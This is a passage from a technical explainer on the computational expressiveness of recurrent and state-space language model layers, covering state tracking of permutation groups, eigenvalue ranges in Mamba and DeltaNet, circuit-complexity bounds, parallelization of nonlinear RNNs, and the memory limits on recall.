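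A two-layer model tracks the same chain. The first layer multiplies its state by −1 at each swap. The second layer stores a point at 0, 120 or 240 degrees on a circle and rotates it by a multiple of 120 degrees, forward or backward depending on the sign of the first layer's state.

The number of diagonal layers needed equals the number of times one must take commutators before only the identity permutation is left. Tracking three cups therefore takes two layers, and tracking four takes three. With five cups, repeatedly taking commutators never leaves only the identity, so no fixed number of diagonal layers can solve the S5 problem in finite precision, even if TC0 equals NC1.

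Training often fails to find the solutions that the theorem guarantees. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested them on up to 1,000. They counted a success if a model stayed above 90% accuracy at length 100 or more, and reported the best of three runs. AUSSM, the diagonal model with complex entries of size 1, succeeded with one layer on all six commutative groups they tried. Two layers should also have been enough for the permutations of three objects (S3) and the even permutations of four (A4), but the two-layer model failed on both. A one-layer nonlinear RNN learned both up to length 1,000, so the tasks were learnable. AUSSM failed on S3 from a random start, but when training began close to the hand-built solution, it learned the task and stayed accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

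### What Mamba can still do

Standard Mamba failed on every group in these experiments, including parity. Its diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1, which rules out rotations. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) shows which regular languages such a model can handle with a fixed number of bits after the binary point. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. A diagonal model with nonnegative entries can handle a regular language exactly when the language is star-free, meaning that recognizing it never requires counting modulo some number.

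The strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, together with the empty string, form a star-free language. A nonempty string belongs to it if it starts with 0, ends with 1 and never contains 00 or 11. Checking this takes no counting. The language of strings with an even number of ones is not star-free.

The basic operation needed to recognize star-free languages is overwriting a memory. In the flip-flop task, a string contains instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the last bit written. A diagonal entry of 0 erases the old value so the new term can replace it, and an entry of 1 keeps the old value. Two layers are enough, because the first can record the latest instruction and the second can use that record to overwrite or keep the bit. After about 1,400 training steps, a small Mamba model made no errors, even on strings with longer gaps between writing and reading. In earlier experiments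 on the same data, transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000 steps. So although Mamba and transformers are both confined to TC0, Mamba is better at this kind of state tracking.

Sarrof and colleagues also trained Mamba on 27 formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested it on strings of 51 to 100. It generalized perfectly on all 11 star-free languages and did poorly on the seven regular languages that are not star-free. The other nine languages, such as the one whose strings have equal numbers of a, b and c in that order, require counters that can grow without limit. A Mamba layer can keep such a counter by using a diagonal entry of 1 and adding or subtracting at each token. Mamba learned these languages at the training lengths but generalized to longer strings less well than transformers.

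Mamba can therefore count but cannot compute whether the count is odd, and the rescaling after the recurrence makes parity even harder to recover.

### Why parity needs a negative eigenvalue

Parity becomes easy if the layer can multiply its state by −1. Starting from 1, the state changes sign at every one in the input and stays the same at every zero. On the input 1101, the state becomes −1, 1, 1 and then −1, and the final −1 means the number of ones is odd. The state needs only two values however long the string is.

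With nonnegative multipliers, the state does not alternate this way on a string of ones. If each 1 applies h → h/2 + 1, the states starting from 0 are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. They approach 2 from below, and with a fixed number of bits they eventually become identical. If each 1 applies h → h + 1, the states keep growing.

Grazzi and colleagues extend this argument from diagonal matrices to all transition matrices by using eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv, so that the matrix only rescales v. When the same token repeats, the layer multiplies its state by the same matrix again and again, and the powers of the eigenvalues determine what happens in the long run. If they are all nonnegative real numbers, the state eventually settles or grows steadily. At least one layer therefore needs an eigenvalue that is negative or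 complex. (The exception, as before, is the construction in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which relies on rounding.)

DeltaNet's transition matrix I − βkkᵀ has the eigenvalue 1 − β in the direction of k and the eigenvalue 1 in every direction orthogonal to k. The original design keeps β between 0 and 1, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and DeltaNet cannot solve parity. Grazzi and colleagues propose doubling β, which extends the range of the first eigenvalue to [−1, 1]. For Mamba, they replace each diagonal entry s of the transition matrix with 2s − 1. Neither change adds computation, and the matrices still never increase the norm of the state.

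They trained each version on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested it on 40 to 256, with scores scaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect:

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba, original range | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, extended range | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, original range | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, extended range | 1.000 | 0.971 |

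These are the best of three runs. The change solved parity for both models, but only DeltaNet came close to solving modular arithmetic. Counting modulo 3 needs a state that cycles through three values, which repeated multiplication by a real number cannot produce. Multiplying by −1 makes the state alternate between two values, while other real multipliers make it shrink, grow or stay the same. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in a transition matrix or in a product of several. DeltaNet can meet this requirement because products of its matrices can have complex eigenvalues, which products of real diagonal matrices cannot.

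Despite these results, several widely used models keep the original range. Olmo Hybrid includes the extension, but Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not.

### Swaps as reflections

A doubled β also lets DeltaNet exchange two numbers. Take k = (1, −1)/√2, which has length 1, and a state that holds the numbers 3 and 7. The matrix I − βkkᵀ leaves their sum alone and multiplies their difference by 1 − β:

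- β = 1 gives ½ · [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which replaces both numbers with their average, 5.
- β = 2 gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which exchanges them and leaves 7 and 3.

Averaging the two numbers erases their order, which the layer was supposed to track. Exchanging them loses no information, and a second exchange restores the original order. The matrix with β = 2 is a reflection because it reverses the direction k and leaves vectors at right angles to k unchanged.

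A layer can track five cups by storing five different numbers and swapping two of them with a vector k whose only nonzero entries are 1/√2 and −1/√2 at those positions. One layer can therefore solve the S5 problem exactly if every update either swaps two cups or does nothing. This restricted problem is still hard in terms of circuit complexity, because swaps generate all 120 permutations. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet on it with sequences of 32 updates. With the extended range, one layer learned the task fully and generalized to longer sequences, while even five layers with the original range generalized only slightly beyond the training length. Mamba did poorly with either range, which fits the limits on diagonal models.

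The construction requires exact reflections. In the GDN layer of Olmo Hybrid, the factor α and half of β both lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the layer can only approach a perfect swap. If each step shrank the relevant part of the state by 1%, less than 0.005% of it would remain after 1,000 steps. A linear update cannot push a slightly wrong state back to the nearest correct one. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work finding that small errors can accumulate in linear RNNs and spoil the state over long sequences.

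### Why five objects need four reflections

Many updates move more than two objects. For example, one update might turn the row of cups ABCDE into EABCD, moving the last cup to the front and each of the others one place to the right. Four swaps make the same change. Swapping places 4 and 5 gives ABCED, then swapping 3 and 4 gives ABECD, swapping 2 and 3 gives AEBCD, and swapping 1 and 2 gives EABCD.

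No shorter list of swaps works. Each matrix I − βkkᵀ leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged, so in five dimensions, a product of three such matrices always leaves at least a plane of vectors unchanged. The five-cup cycle leaves unchanged only the vectors whose entries are all equal, which form a line. Three factors therefore cannot produce it, whatever their values of k and β. In general, Grazzi and colleagues show that a permutation that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 reflections.

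A model could get its four reflections by spreading each update over four tokens. When Grazzi and colleagues wrote each permutation of S5 as four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet with the extended range stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. With one token per permutation, every model they tried fell to zero whole-sequence accuracy before length 30. Tokenization can therefore determine how much expressive power a layer needs. Ordinary text often spreads an update over several tokens, so the restriction may be less severe in practice.

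Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, build the repetition into the layer. For each token, the layer computes several keys, values and βs and applies the DeltaNet update once for each. The transition matrix is then a product of several factors:

A_t = (I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ) ⋯

The keys must differ, because factors with the same k merge into one. The implementation lengthens the sequence, runs the ordinary DeltaNet code and keeps only the last output for each token. Using four reflections per token therefore makes the recurrence four times as long, and running it takes four times as much time.

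Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512. As the theory predicts, tracking S3 required two reflections per token and tracking S5 required four. Models limited to the original eigenvalue range, which excludes negative values, failed even at the training length, however many factors they had. Repeated updates therefore do not make up for the lack of negative eigenvalues.

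The permutations of four objects (S4) and the even permutations of five (A5) needed only two reflections, although counting swaps suggests three and four. Both groups can also be represented as rotations in three dimensions, S4 as the 24 rotations of a cube and A5 as the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. The trained model appears to use this representation for S4. One of its heads used values of β near 2 for both factors, and three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in its keys. The lower bound of four reflections for the five-cup cycle still holds when the state is a row of five numbers, but a different representation of the group can require fewer. The full group S5 has no such representation in three dimensions.

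### Adding layers instead

Stacking layers is another way to combine reflections. Suppose a DeltaNet has to count tokens modulo 3. Its first layer flips a sign at every token, which gives the second layer a signal for whether the current position is odd or even. The second layer reflects its state across one line in a plane at odd positions, and across another line at 60 degrees to the first at even positions. Two consecutive reflections rotate the state by 120 degrees, so it returns to its starting point after six tokens. Each of the six states corresponds to one remainder modulo 3.

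Siems and colleagues extend this idea to the group of all rotations and reflections of any regular polygon, which for a triangle is S3. Two layers are enough in theory, but in their experiments a DeltaNet with one reflection per token needed three layers to do well on S3 and could not learn S4 even with five. Using more reflections per token within a layer worked much better than adding layers.

Siems and colleagues (2026) collect the best known depth bounds. GDN with the extended range can track every permutation group with four layers, and one layer is provably too few for any cyclic group with more than two elements. DeltaProduct with two or three reflections per token needs at most three layers to track S5. One layer is not enough if the transition matrices never enlarge the state and the state takes only finitely many values, as in most known constructions for groups.

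### Cheaper ways to rotate

The main proposal in *Complex KDA* gets its second reflection almost for free. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is a variant of GDN that multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own factor, so its transition matrix is (I − βkkᵀ)D with D diagonal. Siems and colleagues let the entries of D range from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. With D = diag(−1, 1), β = 2 and k = (1, 1)/√2, the product is

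[[0, −1], [−1, 0]] · diag(−1, 1) = [[0, −1], [1, 0]],

which rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Other choices of k give every other angle. GDN cannot do this in one step, because it multiplies all coordinates by the same factor α, and its matrix then has only real eigenvalues.

One layer of the modified model can track every finite group of rotations in three dimensions, including A5, whose word problem is NC1-complete because the group is not solvable. S5 takes three layers, and one is too few under the same assumptions as for DeltaProduct. The modified code ran at 96–97% of the speed of standard KDA. When trained on S3 and S4, KDA with both extended ranges generalized to longer sequences better than the other KDA settings tested.

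RWKV-7, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, changes the correction. Its matrix is a diagonal matrix minus k(v ⊙ k)ᵀ, where v ⊙ k is the entrywise product of k and a second vector v, so the layer can erase different coordinates at different rates. Despite this added freedom, RWKV-7 has the same bounds as GDN on the number of layers needed for groups in the comparison by Siems and colleagues. Four layers are enough for S5, and one is too few. Peng and colleagues proved that four layers can recognize every regular language, but their construction uses matrices that can enlarge the state, which may make it unstable. All these designs with a low-rank correction stay inside PNC1, so they cannot compute much more than shallow circuits can.

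### Sparse matrices that can represent any machine

The matrices that simulate a finite-state machine have a single nonzero entry in each column. In *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025) observe that the product of two such matrices has the same property. A program can therefore multiply them by computing only the row and value of each column's nonzero entry, which takes about N operations for N × N matrices instead of N³. Their model, PD-SSM, uses matrices of the form PD, where P has a single 1 in each column and D is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers.

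Unlike a product of reflections, P can also map two states to the same state, as "set x to 4" does. A single layer with N coordinates can therefore simulate any machine with N states, and the authors prove that some of these machines need at least N − 1 coordinates in any one-layer model that represents each state by a single vector. D lets the layer encode counters with fewer coordinates, since one rotating complex number can count modulo any fixed number.

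The sparse form makes training harder. The layer mixes several stored matrices according to the token and keeps only the largest entry in each column. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change which entry is largest, so the true gradient of this selection is zero almost everywhere, and Terzić and colleagues train with the gradient of a smoother function instead. Producing P also takes extra time and memory, so PD-SSM runs slower than a diagonal model even though its scan has the same asymptotic complexity.

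The table compares the designs for a sequence of L tokens and a state of N coordinates, leaving out constant factors. The compute figures come from Terzić and colleagues, and most of the depth bounds come from *Complex KDA*. Designs with a low-rank correction take about LN² operations when they run step by step. Their parallel versions do more arithmetic but need fewer sequential steps.

| Transition matrix | Example | Cost of the recurrence | Layers that suffice for S5 |
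|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Mamba, AUSSM | LN | no fixed number |
| One reflection | GDN, β up to 2 | LN² | 4 |
| Diagonal minus a flexible correction | RWKV-7 | LN² | 4 |
| One reflection and signed diagonal | Complex KDA | LN² | 3 |
| Four reflections | DeltaProduct | four times that of one reflection | 1 |
| One nonzero entry per column | PD-SSM | LN | 1 |
| Dense | IDS4 | LN³ in a scan | 1 |

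Another way to avoid the heavy computation that dense matrices require is to choose transitions from a fixed set. *Yggdrasil* (2026) stores such a set, and each layer uses the layer below to select one transition per token. This design can also simulate every finite-state machine.

Terzić and colleagues tested PD-SSM on four small automaton tasks, training on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and testing on 40 to 256. PD-SSM averaged 98.8%, compared with 79.5% for a gated DeltaProduct, 77.1% for DeltaNet with the extended range and 54.6% for RWKV-7. RWKV-7 scored 51% on parity, which is close to guessing, even though a single layer can express a solution. An LSTM averaged 100%. The other models' scores came from an earlier benchmark that tried only two state sizes for each, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

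The experiments on A5 and S5 varied how many different permutations could appear as tokens. One-layer PD-SSM kept 100% accuracy with up to 12 permutations on A5 and up to 8 on S5. A one-layer gated DeltaProduct with four reflections fell from 97.9% to 60.5% on A5 as the number rose from 2 to 12, and it reached 57.4% on S5 with 8. With 32 permutations of S5, both models dropped to about 1%, close to chance for 120 possible answers. However, DeltaProduct learned the full S5 problem in its own paper, which trained it on sequences of up to 128 permutations instead of 40. Failures like these depend on the training setup, so they cannot show that an architecture is unable to solve a task.

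Terzić and colleagues also wrote the updates as English sentences about traveling, such as by bus or on foot, with several sentences of different lengths for the same update. They froze a pretrained language model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and replaced its last layer with one trainable recurrent layer. PD-SSM learned both parity and A5 in this form and generalized beyond the 25 sentences used in training. Diagonal layers failed on both tasks, including a complex diagonal layer that can in theory represent parity.

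## What a nonlinear recurrence adds and what it costs in parallel time

The LSTM outscored the linear RNNs on the automaton tasks of Terzić and colleagues. It needs no special transition matrix because a token's effect on a nonlinear RNN can depend on the network's current state, whereas the matrix A_t in a linear layer depends only on the input.

How much power this adds depends on how many bits the state may use. Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, showed that an RNN with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. The network stores a stack of bits in one number. In the version that Merrill and colleagues use in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, the number 1 stands for an empty stack. To push a bit, the network halves the number and adds the bit. The top bit is 1 exactly when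 the number is at least 1. To pop it, the network subtracts the top bit and doubles the result. Starting from an empty stack, pushing 1, 0 and 1 in turn gives 1.5, 0.75 and 1.375, and popping three times gives 0.75, 1.5 and 1 again. Two such stacks can hold the tape of a Turing machine to the left and right of its current position.

Each push adds a binary digit, so a stack of a thousand bits needs a number about a thousand bits long. Later theorists asked what RNNs can do at realistic precision, where counting turned out to matter most. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) and *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) ranked RNNs by whether their state can hold a growing count. An LSTM can add 1 to a memory cell at every token. A GRU, a simpler gated RNN, replaces its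 state with a weighted average of the old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that range. The LSTM's count fits in log precision, so log precision is the natural setting for comparing these networks with linear ones.

### The ceiling for linear RNNs

Every linear RNN is in PNC1, the class of problems that log-depth arithmetic circuits solve by checking the sign of their output. Most of the proof comes from the unrolled sum used to show that S4 and Mamba are in TC0. Each term of that sum is a product of matrices of fixed size, and a tree of depth log n can multiply n of them in pairs. Multiplying two matrices takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. The entries may be fractions, so the circuit stores each one as a pair of integers to avoid division. The model accepts its input if the final output is positive, which is the sign check in the definition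 of PNC1. With log precision, the output has only polynomially many possible values, so the circuit can test for each value separately, which tightens the bound slightly.

The proof holds for any transition matrix that can be computed from the token with simple arithmetic. A better choice of matrix can therefore raise a linear RNN's expressive power to PNC1 but not beyond it.

DeltaNet and RWKV-7 reach this ceiling. Merrill and colleagues show that four layers of either can multiply a list of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and decide whether the top-left entry of the product is positive, which is a PNC1-complete problem. A layer with unrestricted transition matrices could multiply the matrices as they arrive. DeltaNet can only apply matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, so the construction breaks each product into factors of that form. It writes the running product as a row of nine numbers,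 and applying an arbitrary matrix to that row takes up to 694 DeltaNet updates. Each input matrix arrives as nine tokens, which allow only nine updates, so the network groups the matrices into blocks of 78 to get 702 updates per block. Two layers track the position, a third stores the last 1,404 tokens and looks up the next update, and the fourth applies the updates for one block while the next block arrives.

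The lookup table needs a row for every possible sequence of 1,404 tokens, which is more than 10^669 rows. Some updates must also enlarge the state, which practical DeltaNets never do. The theorem establishes which class DeltaNet belongs to, but no trained model could contain this construction.

PD-SSM stays in NC1, because the diagonal factors in a long product of its PD matrices can all move to one side:

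P₁D₁P₂D₂ = P₁P₂ · D₁′D₂,

where D₁′ contains entries of D₁ in the places that P₂ assigns to them. There are only finitely many possible matrices P, so multiplying them is a word problem for a finite monoid. The diagonal part only requires multiplying single numbers. PD-SSM can therefore multiply numbers along a chain of states, but it cannot add up the contributions of several chains, as ordinary matrix multiplication does. If NC1 and PNC1 differ, no number of PD layers solves the 3 × 3 problem. Yet one PD layer can solve the S5 problem, for which GDN needs more than one, so the ranking by complexity class differs from the ranking by number of layers.

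### Following arrows in one pass

Merrill and colleagues use a task called sorted deterministic graph connectivity to show what a nonlinear RNN can do at log precision. The input gives a starting node, a list of arrows between numbered nodes, and a target node. At most one arrow leaves each node, no arrow leads to a lower-numbered node, and the arrows are listed in order of the nodes they leave. The task is to decide whether following the arrows from the starting node leads to the target.

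Suppose the start is node 2, the target is node 5, and the arrows are read in the order 1→3, 2→4, 3→6, 4→5. A reader who remembers only the current node can skip 1→3, follow 2→4, skip 3→6 and follow 4→5 to the target. One pass is enough because the next useful arrow always comes later in the list.

The sorted problem is still L-complete, because any graph with at most one arrow out of each node can be converted to this form by making many copies of it and letting each arrow lead from one copy to the next. The copies act as time steps, so all arrows point forward.

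A counter machine can solve this problem. It is a finite-state machine with a few integer counters that it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. Each node appears in the input as a run of identical symbols, four for node 4, and one counter holds the number of the current node. For each symbol in an arrow's starting node, the machine lowers this main counter by one and raises a helper counter by one. If the main counter ends at exactly zero, the arrow starts at the current node, and the machine stores the endpoint's number in the main counter as it reads the endpoint. Otherwise, it uses the helper counter to restore the main counter's old value while it reads the endpoint. The endpoint always has enough symbols for this, because no arrow leads to a lower-numbered node.

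A single nonlinear layer can simulate any such machine if its update function is a small feed-forward network. Part of the layer's state records the machine's finite state, and the rest holds the counters. The counters never exceed a constant multiple of n, so they fit in log precision. The network can easily test whether a counter is zero because every nonzero integer is at least 1 away from zero.

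A linear layer can also add and subtract, but it cannot make its next update depend on a zero test of its own state. The machine overwrites or restores the current node depending on such a test, and the next test depends on the result. A second layer could test the first layer's count, but a path through the graph may require thousands of tests in a row. This is only an intuition for why stacking layers doesn't help. The formal argument uses circuit depth. Linear RNNs with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the problem unless every problem in L has circuits only slightly deeper than log n.

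Log-precision nonlinear RNNs cannot solve problems outside L, because a program can run them one token at a time while storing only the current state. With polynomial precision, the stack construction applies, and they can solve P-complete problems. The network makes only one update per token, so the input must end with enough blank tokens for the simulated machine to finish.

### The price in depth

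The table compares circuit depths for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, leaving out constant factors. Depth is log n for transformers and PD-SSM, about 3 log n for DeltaNet and RWKV-7, and (log n)² for log-precision nonlinear RNNs.

| Model | Class | A problem it can solve | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | TC0 | majority vote | 16–20 |
| PD-SSM | NC1 | S5 problem | 16–20 |
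| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | sign of an entry in a long 3 × 3 matrix product | 48–60 |
| Nonlinear RNN, log precision | L | sorted graph connectivity | 256–400 |
| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | P | simulating a Turing machine | no known bound of this kind |

A log-precision nonlinear RNN needs circuits 16 to 20 times as deep as those for a transformer. Evaluating these circuits still takes far fewer sequential steps than running the RNN token by token, which takes up to a million steps. The usual claim that nonlinear RNNs cannot run in parallel is therefore too strong at log precision.

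The squared logarithm comes from a scan that merges tables instead of matrices. At log precision, the state has only polynomially many possible values, so a table can list the next state for each one. Merging the tables for two neighbouring steps requires lookups of depth about log n, and there are log n rounds of merging. The circuit has polynomial size, but the polynomial can be enormous. The construction is impractical, since a state of 64 numbers with 16 bits each would need a table with 2^1024 rows.

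The penalty also depends on the unproven conjecture that no L-complete problem has circuits whose depth grows more slowly than (log n)². If one did, all of L would have such circuits, and nonlinear RNNs could run in fewer parallel steps.

### What trained models did

Merrill and colleagues trained a nonlinear RNN, a transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 on graph connectivity and matrix multiplication. The training set had 70,000 examples, each with 1 to 100 nodes or matrices. The test sets covered 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300 nodes or matrices.

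On graphs of the sizes seen in training, all five models reached high accuracy. On larger graphs, the nonlinear RNN stayed almost perfect and the other four became much worse. This matches the theorem's prediction, but the graphs in the experiment were much simpler than those in the theorem. The generator put each node on one of two separate paths and linked it to the next node on that path. The model had to decide whether the first and last nodes were on the same path.

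That question reduces to parity. Consecutive nodes i and i + 1 lie on different paths exactly when the arrow from i to i + 1 is missing, so the first and last nodes share a path if the number of missing arrows is even. For example, if nodes 0, 1 and 4 form one path and nodes 2, 3 and 5 form the other, three arrows are missing (1→2, 3→4 and 4→5), so nodes 0 and 5 are on different paths. Parity is in TC0, and so is this version of the task. The experiment shows that the nonlinear RNN learned a rule that works at greater lengths, but it does not test the gap between PNC1 and L.

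The matrix task had two versions. In one, the models multiplied 3 × 3 matrices modulo a fixed prime, which leaves finitely many possible products and makes the task ordinary state tracking. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear RNN were nearly perfect at the training lengths and lost some accuracy on longer inputs, while the transformer and Mamba did poorly at all lengths. In the other, the models had to decide whether one entry of a product of integer matrices was zero. The same three models stayed perfect or nearly perfect up to 300 matrices. Mamba scored well below them, and the transformer's accuracy fell sharply beyond the training lengths. These results fit the theory better, since both groups of models performed as their classes suggest. The nonlinear RNN had no advantage over DeltaNet and RWKV-7 on this task, which linear RNNs can express.

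### Solving the whole sequence with Newton's method

*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* traces the question of which recurrences can run in parallel to 1975 work by Hyafil and Kung, prompted by the ILLIAC IV, an early parallel machine designed for 256 processors. They showed that parallel processors can speed up linear recursions, but in general not recursions built from rational functions of degree above one. Newton's method gets around this limit for some networks by replacing one nonlinear recurrence with a series of linear ones. The ingredients of this approach had existed for at least thirty years when two groups combined them with the parallel scan in 2023.

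Each Newton iteration takes one scan, so the method's speed depends on how many iterations it needs. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) relates this number to whether small differences in the state shrink or grow over time. If they shrink, the system is predictable, and the method takes time proportional to (log n)² at worst, the same growth as in the circuit bound for L. If they grow, as in weather, the method converges too slowly to be useful.

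Newton's method improves its guesses by reducing the mismatch between the guessed state at each token and the state computed from the guess at the previous token. In a chaotic system, a small mismatch doesn't mean the guesses are close to the true states, because a sequence with a tiny mismatch at the first token and none afterwards can still end up far from the true state.

The condition that guarantees fast convergence of Newton's method conflicts with state tracking. It requires the difference between any two states to shrink at every update, so runs that start in different states eventually become indistinguishable, but a network that tracks parity must keep its two states distinct indefinitely. The condition isn't necessary for fast convergence. The update h → −h preserves every difference, yet Newton's method solves it in one iteration because it is linear. For a nonlinear network that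 tracks something harder than parity, the theory doesn't establish how many iterations to expect.

*ParaRNN* adapts the GRU and the LSTM, and reports that three iterations were enough in every case on language models. Its parallel code ran up to 665 times as fast as a naive step-by-step version, and its GRU layer ran about 2.6 times as fast as Mamba's at a length of 512 tokens.

To make the merges practical to compute, *ParaRNN* restricts all the recurrent weight matrices to diagonal ones. A GRU with a thousand coordinates then acts as a thousand separate RNNs, each with a single number as its state, and only the feed-forward network after the layer mixes them. One such layer still learned parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a transformer scored close to chance. The tests did not include the S5 problem, so they do not measure how much tracking ability the restriction removes.

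With about 7 billion weights, the two nonlinear models, an LSTM and a GRU, predicted text better than a transformer but worse than Mamba-2. Their perplexities (lower is better) were 9.16 for the LSTM and 9.19 for the GRU. The transformer scored 9.55 and Mamba-2 scored 8.62. The nonlinear models also used a short convolution and gated connections borrowed from Mamba, so their lead over the transformer may not come from the recurrence.

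*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) changes the solver and keeps the original network. One variant approximates the derivatives, which takes less computation, and another limits the size of each Newton step. The approximation is fastest when it converges reliably, while limiting the steps is more stable for networks in which small differences barely shrink over time.

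### Larger states, run one step at a time

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, doubt that Newton's method is worth the trouble. The derivatives take a lot of memory, diagonal matrices make the network less expressive, and nobody knows in advance how many iterations a new design will need. Their model runs one step at a time but has a much larger state than a classical RNN. The state H is a matrix, and the update is

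Z_t = tanh(H_{t−1}W + k_t v_tᵀ)

H_t = f_t H_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) Z_t

The term k_t v_tᵀ is the same as in linear attention. W is a learned matrix, the same for every token, and the forget gate f_t is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the token. The tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so the state cannot grow without limit.

Mishra and colleagues argue that classical RNNs model language poorly because their states are small, not because their updates are nonlinear. With about 410 million weights, a plain RNN with a state of 1,360 numbers had a perplexity of 33.45 on Wikipedia text, while M²RNN, with a state of 86,016 numbers, reached 22.97. The forget gate accounts for much of this gain, since adding it alone to the plain RNN lowered perplexity to 26.95. Adding only the matrix state lowered it to 26.41.

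When tracking permutations of three objects, M²RNN and a GRU trained on sequences of 128 updates were at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of up to 512. A gated DeltaProduct with two reflections per token, which can express the solution, was nearly perfect up to 256 updates, but its accuracy fell on longer sequences. This supports the view that nonlinear recurrence helps a model generalize to longer inputs. However, the permutation group is solvable, so the test doesn't show whether nonlinear recurrence helps with problems outside TC0.

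In language models with 7 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for each token, M²RNN on its own had a perplexity of 13.80, between the linear models Mamba-2 (13.73) and GDN (13.89). It helped more in a GDN hybrid, where replacing a single GDN layer with M²RNN lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and raised the average score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, from 23.1 to 30.4. The same replacement in a Mamba-2 hybrid lowered perplexity only from 13.10 to 13.01, and the LongBench average fell from 18.8 to 13.1.

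Mishra and colleagues attribute the gains in hybrids to expressive power that linear layers lack. If that were the whole explanation, Mamba-2 should have benefited more, because its diagonal matrices make it the less expressive of the two. (*M²RNN* describes GDN as diagonal too, but its transition matrix is not.)

The slowdown from running step by step depends on the number of layers that do it and the length of the context. With one M²RNN layer, the GDN hybrid trained within 6% of its original speed at contexts of up to 16,000 tokens. When Mishra and colleagues split a context of 128,000 tokens across eight GPUs, one M²RNN layer slowed the Mamba-2 hybrid by about 26%, because each GPU had to wait for the final state from the one before it. They measured this with a single batch in progress, which is the worst case, and the model was still 2.6 times as fast as a transformer.

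Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Linear Attention*, also train a nonlinear layer one step at a time. The layer holds several memories like DeltaNet's and gives the largest share of each update to those that best predicted the new value, so the update depends on the state. In models with 1.3 billion weights, it trained about half as fast as GDN. Newton's method could be used in principle, but they do not yet have an implementation that beats their optimized step-by-step code. With 374 million weights, a gated version averaged 45.4% on commonsense tests, slightly above GDN's 45.0% but below the 46.6% that Kimi Delta Attention, a linear layer, achieved.

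Another approach is to apply a linear model repeatedly until it behaves like a nonlinear one. In *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*, Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) run Mamba-2 over the whole sequence, feed its output back in alongside the original input, and repeat until the output stops changing. Each pass can use the usual parallel code, but in the final result each state is a nonlinear function of the previous one. Trained on S5 sequences of 32 updates, the model solved sequences of up to 128 by using more passes. An ordinary 16-layer Mamba-2 failed beyond the training length.

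Schöne and colleagues suspect that only a few tokens in ordinary text require a nonlinear update. They imitated such text with sequences of 256 tokens in which about one token in ten applied an even permutation of five objects and the rest left the objects in place. The model learned the rule with eight passes during training, and it still worked when half the tokens applied a permutation and the number of passes at test time was unlimited. A classical RNN would need 256 sequential steps for each sequence. They also trained language models of this kind with up to 1.3 billion weights on 207 billion tokens. These outperformed the ordinary versions on standard benchmarks but needed several passes over every token.

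## What a fixed-size memory cannot do: recall and copying

A better transition matrix or a nonlinear update lets a recurrent model do more with its state, but the state's fixed size still limits recall. In index lookup, the simplest recall task, the model reads n bits and then an index i, and must output the i-th bit. A simple constant-depth circuit can do this, with one gate per position to check whether the index points there and the bit is 1, and an OR gate to combine the results. But no recurrent model of fixed width can solve it at every length, not even a log-precision nonlinear RNN, which can solve L-complete problems.

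### Counting the states

A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, and there are 2^n lists of n bits. If b is less than n, at least two different lists leave the model in the same state. When queried about a position where those lists differ, the model gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for one of them. With two bits of state and lists of three bits, for example, eight lists share four states. If 100 and 101 lead to the same state, the model cannot recover the third bit.

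This proof does not depend on the update rule, so it applies to LSTMs, Mamba and DeltaNet with any number of layers, as long as b is the total number of bits in all the layers' states. Adding weights does not help, because training fixes them before the model reads the list. The result does not rely on an unproved conjecture, unlike the limit on state tracking in transformers.

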